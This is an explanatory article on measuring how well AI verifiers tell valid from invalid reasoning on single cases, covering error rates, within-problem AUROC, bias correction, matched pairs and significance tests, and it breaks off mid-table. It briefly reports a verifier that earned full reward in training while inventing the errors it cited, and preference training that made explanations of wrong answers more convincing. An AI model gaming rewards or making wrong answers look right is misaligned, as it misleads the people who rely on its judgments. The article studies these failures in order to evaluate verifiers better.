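# How well AI verifiers tell valid from invalid reasoning case by case

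## What a verifier decides and how it can be wrong

An AI verifier is a model or program that reads an argument and labels it valid or invalid, or gives it a score. The argument may be a mathematical proof, a worked solution to an exam problem or the reasoning in a research paper. Developers usually build a verifier by instructing or training a large language model to look for mistakes. The model writes an analysis of the argument and ends with a verdict. It mostly has to work without a reference solution, because the arguments people most want to check are often ones whose answers nobody knows yet. Proof assistants such as Lean offer much greater certainty because they check every step mechanically, but they need a proof written in a formal language. Most arguments exist only in ordinary prose, so a verifier has to work from that.

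### What people use verifiers for

The simplest use of a verifier is grading. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built an automatic grader that marks proofs of olympiad problems (long problems from secondary-school mathematics competitions), given a reference solution and marking guidelines. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, designed another that gives marks from 0 to 7, as the competitions do. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reports that current models still fall short of expert-level agreement.

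An AI reviewer is a verifier that reads a whole research paper and writes a review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, have since found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts by every measure they could construct. But a reviewer can write a good review without being able to give a reliable verdict on the paper.

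Verifiers also choose among candidate solutions. A model that usually fails on a hard problem may still solve it once in a few hundred attempts, and the verifier then has to find that attempt. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe the system they entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system started each problem with 384 attempts, collected sixteen verdicts on each, and accepted a proof only if all sixteen gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues note that "accepted" means only that a proof passed this internal test, so an accepted proof may still be wrong.

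The last use is in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If a problem has a short answer, a simple program can compare the model's answer with the known one. Proofs often have no such answer, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first trained a verifier and then used its scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs.

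### Correct, valid, complete, persuasive

Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below, leaving 1/4. The answer is correct, since 16 goes into 64 four times. The step is invalid because the 6s are digits, not factors, and striking out a shared digit can change a fraction's value. For example, striking out the 2s in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the right answer is 1/2.

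An argument is valid when its steps support its conclusion. The pupil's do not, although the conclusion happens to be true. Many experiments label solutions by their final answers because these are easy to check. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), for instance, counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one. Under that label, a verifier that rejects the pupil's cancellation has made an error. Such results show how well verifiers judge validity only to the extent that right answers come with right reasoning. Shao and colleagues began their project from the observation that "correct answers don't guarantee correct reasoning".

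Completeness concerns how much an argument spells out. A pupil who writes only "16/64 = 4/16 = 1/4" has made no false step but hasn't said why either equality holds. One teacher will accept this and another will ask for more. Shao and colleagues score such cases 0.5, their mark for a proof whose overall logic is sound but which has minor errors or omits details. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. Anyone who converts these marks to "valid" or "invalid" has to decide whether a 0.5 counts as valid, and that decision will affect the verifier's measured error rates. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a verifier that sorts the problems it finds in a proof into critical errors and justification gaps, and notes that a minor gap can sometimes pass for a concise argument.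 A large gap is more serious because missing steps cannot support anything.

Verifiers make errors in both directions, accepting incomplete arguments and rejecting valid ones. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a filter with one check for the final answer and another for whether the reasoning justifies it. The filter disagreed with a stronger model, GPT-5.4, on 17 solutions, and manual inspection found that GPT-5.4 was right on 13 of them. In ten solutions, the reasoning check had accepted an argument that omitted an important step. In two, it had rejected a valid argument for reusing a pattern of reasoning without stating the analogy explicitly enough.

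Persuasiveness is different again, because it concerns an argument's effect on its reader. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanations help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They looked at wrong answers to grade-school word problems that a rater had accepted when shown only the answer. When raters also saw explanations from an early training stage of a small model, Tulu 3.1, they caught 72% of these wrong answers. With explanations from after the model's further training on preferences between responses, they caught 60%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the later training made the explanations of wrong answers more convincing. The raters were language models, so the finding applies fairly directly to verifiers, though "wrong" here again refers to the final answer.

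### Two kinds of error

A verifier can accept an invalid argument or reject a valid one. The table gives invented counts for a verifier that has judged 400 proofs.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Invalid proofs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 300 | 100 | 400 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid arguments that the verifier accepts, here 270/300 = 0.9. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid arguments that it rejects, 70/100 = 0.7. The false positive rate (FPR), which always equals one minus the TNR, is the share of invalid arguments that it accepts, 30/100 = 0.3. The base rate, written p, is the share of all arguments in the collection that are valid, 300/400 = 0.75.

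Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (270 + 70)/400 = 0.85. It depends on the other quantities in a simple way:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × TNR

With the numbers above, accuracy is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85. Accuracy can be misleading. A verifier that accepts everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so its accuracy equals p. It scores 90% on a collection where 90 of 100 arguments are valid and 50% on a collection with equal numbers of valid and invalid arguments, though it doesn't distinguish valid from invalid arguments in either. Zhu and colleagues use the 90% case to explain why they weight right and wrong answers equally.

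A verifier's balanced accuracy is the mean of its TPR and TNR, 0.8 in the table, and does not change with the base rate. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0.5 on any collection, as does one that accepts nine arguments in ten at random, with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.1. Reporting both rates is still more useful, because a lenient verifier and a harsh one can both score 0.8 but need different remedies. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports both and finds that current models mainly struggle to reject invalid proofs.

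How likely an accepted attempt is to be valid also depends on the base rate. Suppose the verifier in the table judges 1,000 attempts at much harder problems, of which only 100 are valid, and its two rates stay the same. It accepts 90 valid attempts and 270 invalid ones, so three quarters of the attempts it accepts are invalid, compared with one tenth in the first collection.

Assuming that the rates stay the same is optimistic. TPR and TNR do not depend arithmetically on the base rate, but they do depend on which arguments the verifier checks. Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers accept correct solutions more readily when the problem is easy, and that they miss more of the errors that stronger models make. A TNR measured on a weak model's mistakes may therefore overstate how well the verifier catches a strong model's mistakes.

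Many verifiers give a score, and the user chooses the minimum score for accepting an argument. Raising this threshold rejects more invalid arguments but also more valid ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes. If a verifier's scores carry no information about validity, the curve is the diagonal, where valid and invalid arguments pass at equal rates. A perfect verifier's curve reaches the corner where the TPR is 1 and the FPR is 0.

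The area under the curve, or AUROC, sums this up in one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen valid argument scores above a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a bare accept-or-reject verdict, the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy. In the table's example, the verifier accepts the valid proof and rejects the invalid one in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of such pairs. It gives both proofs the same verdict in another 34%, and these ties add half that, 17%, for an AUROC of 0.80. The result also depends on which pairs are compared. A pooled AUROC compares arguments from many different problems, while a within-problem AUROC compares only arguments about the same problem.

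All these measures assess only the verdict, so the table counts it as a success when a verifier rejects an invalid proof because of an error that does not exist. Shao and colleagues encountered this problem in training, where a verifier could receive full reward for giving the right score while inventing the errors it cited.

### Questions about a collection and questions about a case

In the table, 300 of the 400 proofs were valid, and the verifier accepted 300. Its acceptance rate therefore matched the true share of valid proofs, 75%, even though 60 of its 400 verdicts were wrong. It accepted 30 invalid proofs and rejected 30 valid ones, so the errors cancelled out in the total.

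The rates in the table are those of an example in Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, who show that with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7 the errors cancel when 75% of the collection is correct. Below that point the verifier reports too high a share, and above it too low a share. The bias is correctable if the two rates are known:

estimated share valid = (share accepted + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

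In the harder collection the verifier accepted 360 of 1,000 attempts. The formula gives (0.36 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.06/0.6 = 0.1, which is the true share. In practice the user must estimate TPR and TNR from a human-labelled sample. For a verifier like this one that accepts 30% of a very large collection, Lee and colleagues find that about 200 labelled examples narrow the confidence interval to less than 0.1. The method requires a verifier that can distinguish valid from invalid reasoning at least somewhat. As TPR + TNR approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the correction becomes unstable. The correction is undefined for the verifier that accepts everything.

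So with this correction, a mediocre verifier can estimate rather well what share of a set of proofs is valid. The correction doesn't help determine whether a particular proof is valid. The user learns that about 100 of the 1,000 attempts are valid, but can't identify which ones any better than before.

Results from Luong and colleagues suggest how much better AI graders can do on average marks than on single proofs. Their grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with human marks at 0.96 on a basic set of problems and 0.93 on an advanced one. When models had to put single proofs into one of four grades, the best model agreed with the human grade 54% of the time. Part of the difference comes from averaging over 30 problems, which smooths out individual errors. But the models grading single proofs also lacked the reference solution and marking guidelines, so the two figures do not isolate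 the effect of averaging. Luong and colleagues recommend using their grader to supplement human checking wherever an individual grade has to be accurate.

Several common uses need only the answer about the collection, such as ranking models on a benchmark, estimating how much of a large library of machine-written proofs is sound, and following a training run. Moshkov and colleagues tracked their training run by having GPT-5.5 grade proofs for 133 problems. A grader that is somewhat too lenient will still show whether the proofs are improving, provided its leniency stays about the same throughout training. I would not assume that it does, given what Zhou and colleagues found about the errors of stronger models.

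Other uses depend on each individual verdict being correct. A contestant wants the right mark for one proof, an editor has to decide about one paper, and a mathematician who builds on a lemma needs that lemma to hold. It doesn't help any of them if the verifier's mistakes cancel out across other cases.

Choosing among candidate solutions also belongs in this group, and it requires a more specific judgment. The candidates all address the same problem, so the verifier has to rank a valid argument above invalid ones that share its topic, its notation and often its final answer. Knowing that a problem is easy, and that most attempts at it are therefore valid, doesn't help the verifier choose between them.

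In training, each proof earns its own reward, but the model learns from many thousands of them, so random errors partly cancel out. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out, so training will reinforce whatever kind of invalid argument the verifier tends to accept. Several verifiers can share such errors. At the 2026 olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' verifier and a separate jury of models both gave their system roughly 32 points. The official graders gave it 30, and the whole difference came from two proofs that both sets of models had overrated.

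## Measuring discrimination on single cases

A good measure of per-instance discrimination gives no credit for what a verifier could do without reading the argument. One way to check a measure is to see how it scores a hypothetical verifier that reads only the problem, accepting every argument about an easy problem and rejecting every argument about a hard one. This verifier couldn't help someone tell a valid proof from an invalid proof of the same theorem, so a good measure should score it at chance.

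Accuracy fails the check. Suppose a model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and the collection holds equally many attempts at each. The problem-only verifier can then judge 90% of the attempts correctly by accepting every attempt at an easy problem and rejecting every attempt at a hard one. Its TPR and TNR are both 0.9, so balanced accuracy also fails, although it does detect a verifier that accepts everything. Pooled AUROC has the same weakness, and a short derivation shows how large it can be.

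### Splitting the pooled AUROC

AUROC is an average over all pairs of one valid and one invalid argument, with half credit for ties. In some of these pairs both arguments address the same problem, and in the rest they address different problems. If L is the share of same-problem pairs, the overall mean is a weighted mean of the two groups:

pooled AUROC = L × within-problem AUROC + (1 − L) × between-problem AUROC

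*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), dated one day apart, both use this split.

L follows from simple counts. A problem with v valid and w invalid attempts supplies v × w same-problem pairs. With V valid and W invalid attempts in the whole collection, there are V × W pairs altogether, so

L = (sum of v × w over all problems) / (V × W)

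A verifier that reads only the problem gives the same score to every argument about that problem. Every comparison between two arguments about the same problem is then a tie, and ties count as half, so the verifier's within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5 however well its scores track problem difficulty.

If the collection has only one attempt per problem, either v or w is zero for each problem, so L is zero. The pooled AUROC then uses only comparisons between different problems. The within-problem AUROC is undefined and can't be calculated by reanalyzing the same data.

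Collecting more attempts per problem makes the within-problem AUROC measurable but barely changes the pooled AUROC. With N problems and the same number of attempts at each, L is at most 1/N, and it gets smaller as the problems differ more in difficulty. So with 100 problems, if a verifier improved from chance to perfect discrimination within problems and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.005.

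### An example with two problems

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues illustrate the gap with two problems and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the easy problem are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the hard problem is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. Across both problems, ten responses are correct and ten are incorrect, which makes 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

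| Correct response to | Incorrect response to | Pairs | Correct response scores | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Easy problem | 9 × 1 = 9 | the same | 4.5 |
| Hard problem | Hard problem | 1 × 9 = 9 | the same | 4.5 |
| Easy problem | Hard problem | 9 × 9 = 81 | higher | 81 |
| Hard problem | Easy problem | 1 × 1 = 1 | lower | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100 = 0.9. In 18 of the 100 pairs, both members come from the same problem, so L = 0.18. These pairs score 9 out of 18, for a within-problem AUROC of 0.5. The other 82 pairs score 81, for an AUROC of 0.988. The weighted average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.9, which matches the pooled AUROC.

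Calibration tests have the same limitation. Scores are calibrated if arguments that get a score of 0.9 turn out right 90% of the time, and so on for every other score. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 if the question is easy and 0.05 if it is hard. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question.

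Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore introduced an earlier version of the within-problem measure. They took all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and counted how often the correct one had the higher confidence. Apart from the treatment of ties, this is the within-problem AUROC. They compared four ways of getting a confidence score from a model, averaging over nine models and four sets of questions. Asking the model to rate its answer 0 or 1 gave the lowest calibration error but the worst within-question discrimination, 52.2%. Using the probability the model gave to the rating "1" gave the best within-question discrimination, 62.3%, and helped most when they used confidence to weight votes between answers.

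### How large the gap is in practice

Bulut examined research on hidden-state probes, which are small classifiers that use a language model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be right. Published probes reach AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, some from the first four tokens (words or pieces of words) of a response. Bulut asked how well a predictor could do without using the response.

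Bulut's predictor scored each attempt by the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. It reached an AUROC of 0.873, well inside the published range, on 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to use. On 64 graduate-level science questions, with 256 attempts at each by a different model, it reached 0.917.

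Bulut then rebuilt a published probe using 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter model at each of 128 mathematics problems. Four tokens into the response, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Only 22 of the problems had enough variation in outcome for a within-problem test. On the 5,632 attempts at those problems, the probe's within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527). It remained indistinguishable from chance at all ten points Bulut checked, up to 512 tokens.

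Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so a result near chance is not surprising. The problem is that the pooled figure of 0.849 did not show it.

Bulut also checked whether the original probe might have missed within-problem information. Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations, which removes most of what a probe could learn about difficulty, and trained a new probe on the remainder. It reached 0.556 at 32 tokens and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Training a separate probe for each problem showed that the early signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems, which accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 wrong attempts. In two of these problems, the wrong attempts were four to six times shorter than the right ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

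Bulut ran these extra checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory. The probe results come from one small model on mathematics problems. They concern predictions made early in a response, so they do not show how well a verifier can judge a finished argument.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues scored finished responses by certainty, meaning how strongly a model favours its leading candidates for the next token, averaged over the response. Five models answered competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions. The table gives results for one certainty measure, the gap between the model's raw scores for its most probable and twentieth most probable tokens.

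| Model | Same question | Different questions | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.633 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.848 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.619 | 0.839 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.498 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.526 | 0.686 | 0.684 |
| Average | 0.583 | 0.801 | 0.799 |

On average, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions, so pooled AUROC is almost the same as between-question AUROC. Gemma 4-26B's certainty scores have a higher pooled AUROC than GPT-OSS-20B's, even though Gemma's scores are at chance within questions. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tested 60 combinations of model, question set and certainty score. Between-question AUROC was higher than within-question AUROC in all 60, and the difference was statistically clear in 47.

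The table weights each question by its number of pairs, as the split requires. A question with five right answers out of ten has 25 pairs, while one with nine right has 9. If every question counts equally, the within-question figure for Gemma 4-26B rises from 0.498 to 0.568. Either weighting is defensible, but results that use different weightings are not comparable.

Part of the gap comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. These make comparisons between questions easier and cannot be used in within-question comparisons. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues checked this with a related measure, the chance that the question with the higher success rate also has the higher average certainty. Excluding the questions that the model always or never got right lowered this measure from 0.740 to 0.666, which was no longer clearly higher, statistically, than the question-weighted within-question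 AUROC of 0.615. The limited within-question signal was mostly near the end of the response, where the early probes that Bulut tested could not detect it.

Both studies label responses by their final answers and examine signals from the model that wrote the response. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a similar gap in a separate judge model that reads and scores responses. On 5,000 chat prompts with four responses each, the judge's scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. When used to pick the best response, the judge achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Its scores were so coarse that 67% of comparisons ended in ties. Evaluations need to report the tie rate alongside AUROC, because AUROC gives half credit for each tie and so cannot distinguish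 a verifier that often scores responses equally from one that often scores the wrong response higher.

### What a problem-only baseline adds

Some collections have only one argument per problem. This is usually true of research papers, since few questions have many competing papers, some valid and some not. A tester can still check whether the verifier's scores predict validity better than a baseline that uses only the problem.

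Bulut ran a test of this kind on two small models. The baseline used the problem's difficulty rating, its topic, five simple counts from its text, and the name of the model attempting it. It predicted success on 33 held-out attempts with an AUROC of 0.83. Adding fifteen measurements from the first 512 tokens of the response raised this to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to 0.167. The test found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. With only one attempt per problem, a test like this needs a larger collection of problems.

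When the verifier is a language model, an obvious baseline is to give the same model the problem without the argument and ask how likely an attempt is to be valid. If the pooled AUROC is barely lower than when the model sees the argument, the original figure mostly measured how well the model judges the difficulty of problems.

When each problem has several attempts, the success rate of the other attempts is a stronger baseline, but only for comparisons that pool attempts across problems. Within a problem, this baseline ranks every wrong attempt above every right one. If six of ten attempts are right, for example, each right attempt scores 5/9 and each wrong attempt scores 6/9. The baseline's within-problem AUROC is therefore 0, but this results from leaving each attempt out of its own score, and the proper reference point within problems is still 0.5.

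### When averages are enough

Averages are enough for questions about the whole collection, because the correction from the previous section works even for a weak verifier. For example, if a verifier has a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.6, and half of 100 proofs are valid, it accepts 40 valid proofs and 20 invalid ones, or 60% of the total. The correction gives (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.5, which is the true share of valid proofs, even though a third of the proofs the verifier accepted are invalid.

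This correction is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Accepted valid proofs make up a share p × TPR of the collection, and accepted invalid proofs make up a share (1 − p) × (1 − TNR). Setting the sum of these shares equal to the observed acceptance rate and solving for p gives the formula.

The base rate may differ between the human-labelled sample and the collection of interest. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains unbiased in that case if the TPR and TNR are known, while several rival methods do not. However, the TPR and TNR must be the same in the sample and the collection. Verifiers tend to miss more of the errors that stronger models make, so rates measured on an old model's proofs may not apply to those of a stronger new model.

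Human labels are expensive, and calibrating a verifier is not always the best use of them. The alternative is to label a random sample of the collection and ignore the verifier. Lee and colleagues compare the two, assuming that verifier verdicts are free and unlimited. For a verifier whose TPR and TNR are equal, their condition implies that calibration can give the more precise estimate only if both rates exceed about 0.85. For the verifier in the example above, with rates of 0.8 and 0.6, their formula gives a variance about five times that of labelling the same number of proofs directly. Calibration makes more sense when one labelled sample can serve many collections, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that this reuse depends on the judge behaving the same way towards each model it grades.

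The correction also breaks down when the data contain too few cases of one kind. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged no defects in one batch of AI-agent conversations, and the corrected estimate was zero or below, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether the items that models recommend exist in a catalogue. One catalogue had only three human-labelled examples of missing items, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. The judge's raw rate was quite accurate by comparison, because its 8 false positives partly offset its 16 false negatives, shifting the overall rate by only 0.04. The paper points out that such cancellation limits the error in the rate and "not the per-item reliability".

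Ranking whole systems requires even less accuracy from single verdicts. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) gave a small model, gpt-oss-20b, pairs of answers to the same question and had it pick the one it was more confident was correct, without access to the correct answer. They combined its picks into rankings of 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks. On four of these, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order compared with a ranking by true accuracy. On the fifth, a set of factual questions that are hard for gpt-oss-20b, 20% were in the wrong order, compared with 38.2% when the same judge labelled answers individually as correct or incorrect.

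Almost 60% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones, where correctness gives no reason to prefer either. Remeli and Hardt report that rankings based on these comparisons alone still had a correlation of 0.68 with the accuracy ranking, compared with 0.8 for rankings based on all comparisons. In these cases, the judge's choices depended heavily on whether an answer kept repeating itself after reaching its conclusion. A judge can therefore rank models partly by features of style that correlate with accuracy.

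That result implies that a verifier can score well on a test by responding to each model's style if most of the valid arguments come from a strong model and most of the invalid ones from a weak model. Within-problem AUROC doesn't remove this advantage unless all the arguments about each problem come from the same model.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why unreliable comparisons can still produce a good ranking. Like Remeli and Hardt, Brocai and Becker use the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a strength. If two items differ in strength by d, the stronger one wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). When d is near zero, the outcome is close to a coin toss, so a reversed verdict hardly affects the ranking. A reversed verdict on two items far apart in strength distorts the ranking much more. In a simulation, they gave every judge the same 60%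 agreement with human choices and varied only which pairs the judges got wrong. The rankings were much worse when the errors fell on pairs far apart in strength.

Real judges showed the same pattern. Two models were given pairs of school texts and asked which text was easier to understand. When the order was reversed, the small model Gemma-3-4B chose the same text in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings of 200 texts correlated almost equally well with teachers' ratings, at 0.676 and 0.691.

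Brocai and Becker conclude that evaluations of judges should focus more on pairs that are far apart. This advice is sensible for ranking texts or systems but wrong for testing a proof verifier, whose job is to tell a valid proof from a copy with one broken step, and those are about as close as two arguments can be.

### Scoring matched pairs

A matched pair is two versions of one argument that differ only in whether the reasoning is valid. The next section explains how to make such pairs. The strictest way to score a verifier on them is pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it accepts the valid version and rejects the invalid one.

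A verifier that always gives both versions the same verdict has a pair accuracy of zero. This includes any verifier that accepts everything and any that decides from the problem alone. A verifier that guesses at random, accepting each argument with probability r regardless of its content, gets r × (1 − r) of pairs right, so chance on this measure is at most 25%, not 50%.

A verifier's TPR and TNR do not determine its pair accuracy. Two verifiers that each judge 100 matched pairs with a TPR of 0.8 and a TNR of 0.5 can still differ in pair accuracy.

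| Verdicts on the pair | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts valid, rejects invalid | 30 | 50 |
| Accepts both | 50 | 30 |
| Rejects both | 20 | 0 |
| Rejects valid, accepts invalid | 0 | 20 |

Both verifiers accept 80 of the 100 valid versions and reject 50 of the 100 invalid ones, but their pair accuracies are 30% and 50%, the lowest and highest possible at these rates. A pair counts as right only if both verdicts are right, so pair accuracy cannot exceed the smaller of TPR and TNR, here 50%. It also cannot fall below TPR + TNR − 1, here 30%, because the 20 wrong verdicts on valid versions can affect at most 20 of the 50 pairs whose invalid version the verifier rejected, which leaves at least 30 pairs right.

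Verifier B has higher pair accuracy, but it also gets 20 pairs backwards. The share of right pairs minus the share of reversed pairs always equals TPR + TNR − 1, so if two verifiers have the same TPR and TNR, the one with higher pair accuracy also reverses more pairs. Someone who submits a single argument and acts on the verdict has no reason to prefer B, because both verifiers have the same error rates. Reporting all four counts lets readers see how the verifiers differ. Verifier A gives both versions the same verdict in 70 pairs, so its verdicts mostly depend on features that the two versions share. Verifier B usually distinguishes the versions but often in the wrong direction, perhaps because its verdicts vary at random from run to run.

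If the verifier gives scores, the tester can also count how often the valid version gets the higher score. A verifier may rank most pairs correctly and still have low pair accuracy because both scores in a pair often fall on the same side of the threshold. A different threshold may help in that case, but no single threshold will help if the valid version scores higher in only about half the pairs.

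### Testing whether a difference is real

McNemar's test is the standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores the cases where the two results agree and checks whether the disagreements split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. For matched pairs, it compares the number of right pairs with the number of reversed ones, which would be equally likely if the verifier's verdicts had nothing to do with validity. Verifier B's split of 50 to 20 would then be very improbable (p < 0.001). With only ten pairs in the same proportions, the split would be 5 to 2, which would not be statistically significant (p = 0.45).

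The same test can compare two verifiers on the same arguments. For example, one verifier might be right on 150 of 200 proofs and the other on 140. If there are 12 proofs that only the first gets right and 2 that only the second gets right, the p-value is about 0.01. If there are 40 and 30 such proofs, the p-value is about 0.28. The difference in accuracy is five percentage points in both cases, so the two accuracy figures are not enough to tell whether the difference is due to chance.

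Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, used the test to see whether newer or larger judge models were better than their immediate predecessors. They ran 18 comparisons, each restricted to examples where both judges gave a readable verdict, and applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. Only two improvements were significant after the correction, both between the two smallest Qwen3 models in the study (1.7 and 4 billion parameters). None of the nine comparisons between successive releases of another model, MiniMax, was significant even without the correction.

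McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten altered versions of one proof are not independent, because a verifier that misunderstands the proof may misjudge all ten. The same applies to many attempts at one problem. A standard remedy is a bootstrap clustered by problem. The tester draws problems at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original collection, keeps all the attempts at each, and recalculates the measure. The tester repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the resulting values form the 95% confidence interval.

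Clustering can make intervals much wider. Bulut's pooled AUROC of 0.849 came from 1,024 attempts, but its interval ran from 0.735 to 0.919 because the attempts covered only 128 problems. The natural cluster in studies of AI reviewers is the paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether points from different reviewers were similar, over 65,704 pairs. It computed the intervals by resampling the 82 papers instead of the pairs. In each round it also redrew GPT-5.4's error rates, which it had estimated from only 164 labelled pairs, so that the intervals included the uncertainty in correcting for those errors.

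### A procedure for testing a verifier

1. Collect several attempts at each problem, all from the same model, and have people label the reasoning as valid or invalid. Choose problems that the model solves some of the time, since a problem with only valid or only invalid attempts contributes nothing within problems. In the study by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, a third of the combinations of model and question were unusable for this reason.

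2. Run the verifier with the argument removed, so that it has only the problem, and record the pooled AUROC of that baseline next to the verifier's own.

3. Calculate the within-problem AUROC. State how many problems it rests on, whether they count equally or by number of pairs, and how often scores tie.

4. Add matched pairs and report all four counts, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Include some pairs that differ only by a neutral edit, to find out how often the verdict changes when validity does not.

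5. Compute every interval by resampling problems, and plan the size of the test accordingly. Even with one matched pair from each of 100 separate problems, a pair accuracy of 40% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

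## Building invalid arguments to test a verifier

To test a verifier on single cases, testers need arguments they already know to be valid or invalid, preferably some of each about the same problem. There are four main ways to get invalid arguments.

One way to test a verifier is to collect proofs that models have written and ask experts to mark them, as *AdvancedMathBench* does. These proofs contain the kinds of errors that the verifier will encounter in use. But expert marking is expensive, and the tester can't choose which errors the proofs contain. The valid and invalid proofs also differ in length, method and style, so a good score doesn't show what the verifier responded to.

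Putting one error into a valid argument gives the tester more control, because they know where the error is and can score the verifier on both the valid and invalid versions. Researchers have done this to olympiad proofs, worked solutions and whole research papers. But the edit may produce an error nobody would make, or it may leave the argument valid.

A tester can also pair a correct final answer with invalid reasoning. This exposes verifiers that solve the problem themselves and only compare answers, but it doesn't test how they handle errors that lead to a plausible wrong answer.

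Finally, a tester can instruct or train a model to argue for a false claim. Any such argument must contain an error, so the tester can label it invalid without finding the error. But a verifier that knows the claim is false can reject the argument without reading it.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests proof checking on both natural and injected errors. The test includes 38 proofs from an automatic theorem prover, some with randomly injected errors. It also includes proofs from four language models, which made their own errors. The theorem prover's proofs were easier to control. The models often used unusual features of the proof language, which made some proofs technically invalid "yet arguably correct in spirit". Natural errors can therefore be harder to label than injected ones.

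### One proof and five variants

The table gives a valid proof that if a and b are positive numbers and a² > b², then a > b. It also gives a reworded control and four broken versions of the proof.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Since a² > b², the difference a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is positive. Both a and b are positive, so a + b is positive. Dividing by a + b gives a − b > 0, so a > b. |
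| Reworded | The numbers a and b are positive, so their sum is too. By assumption, (a + b)(a − b) = a² − b² > 0. Dividing by the positive number a + b leaves a − b > 0, which means that a > b. |
| Missing premise | Since a² > b², the difference a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is positive. Dividing by a + b gives a − b > 0, so a > b. |
| Circular | Since a² > b², the difference a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b) is positive. Of two positive numbers, the one with the larger square is the larger. So a − b > 0, and a > b. |
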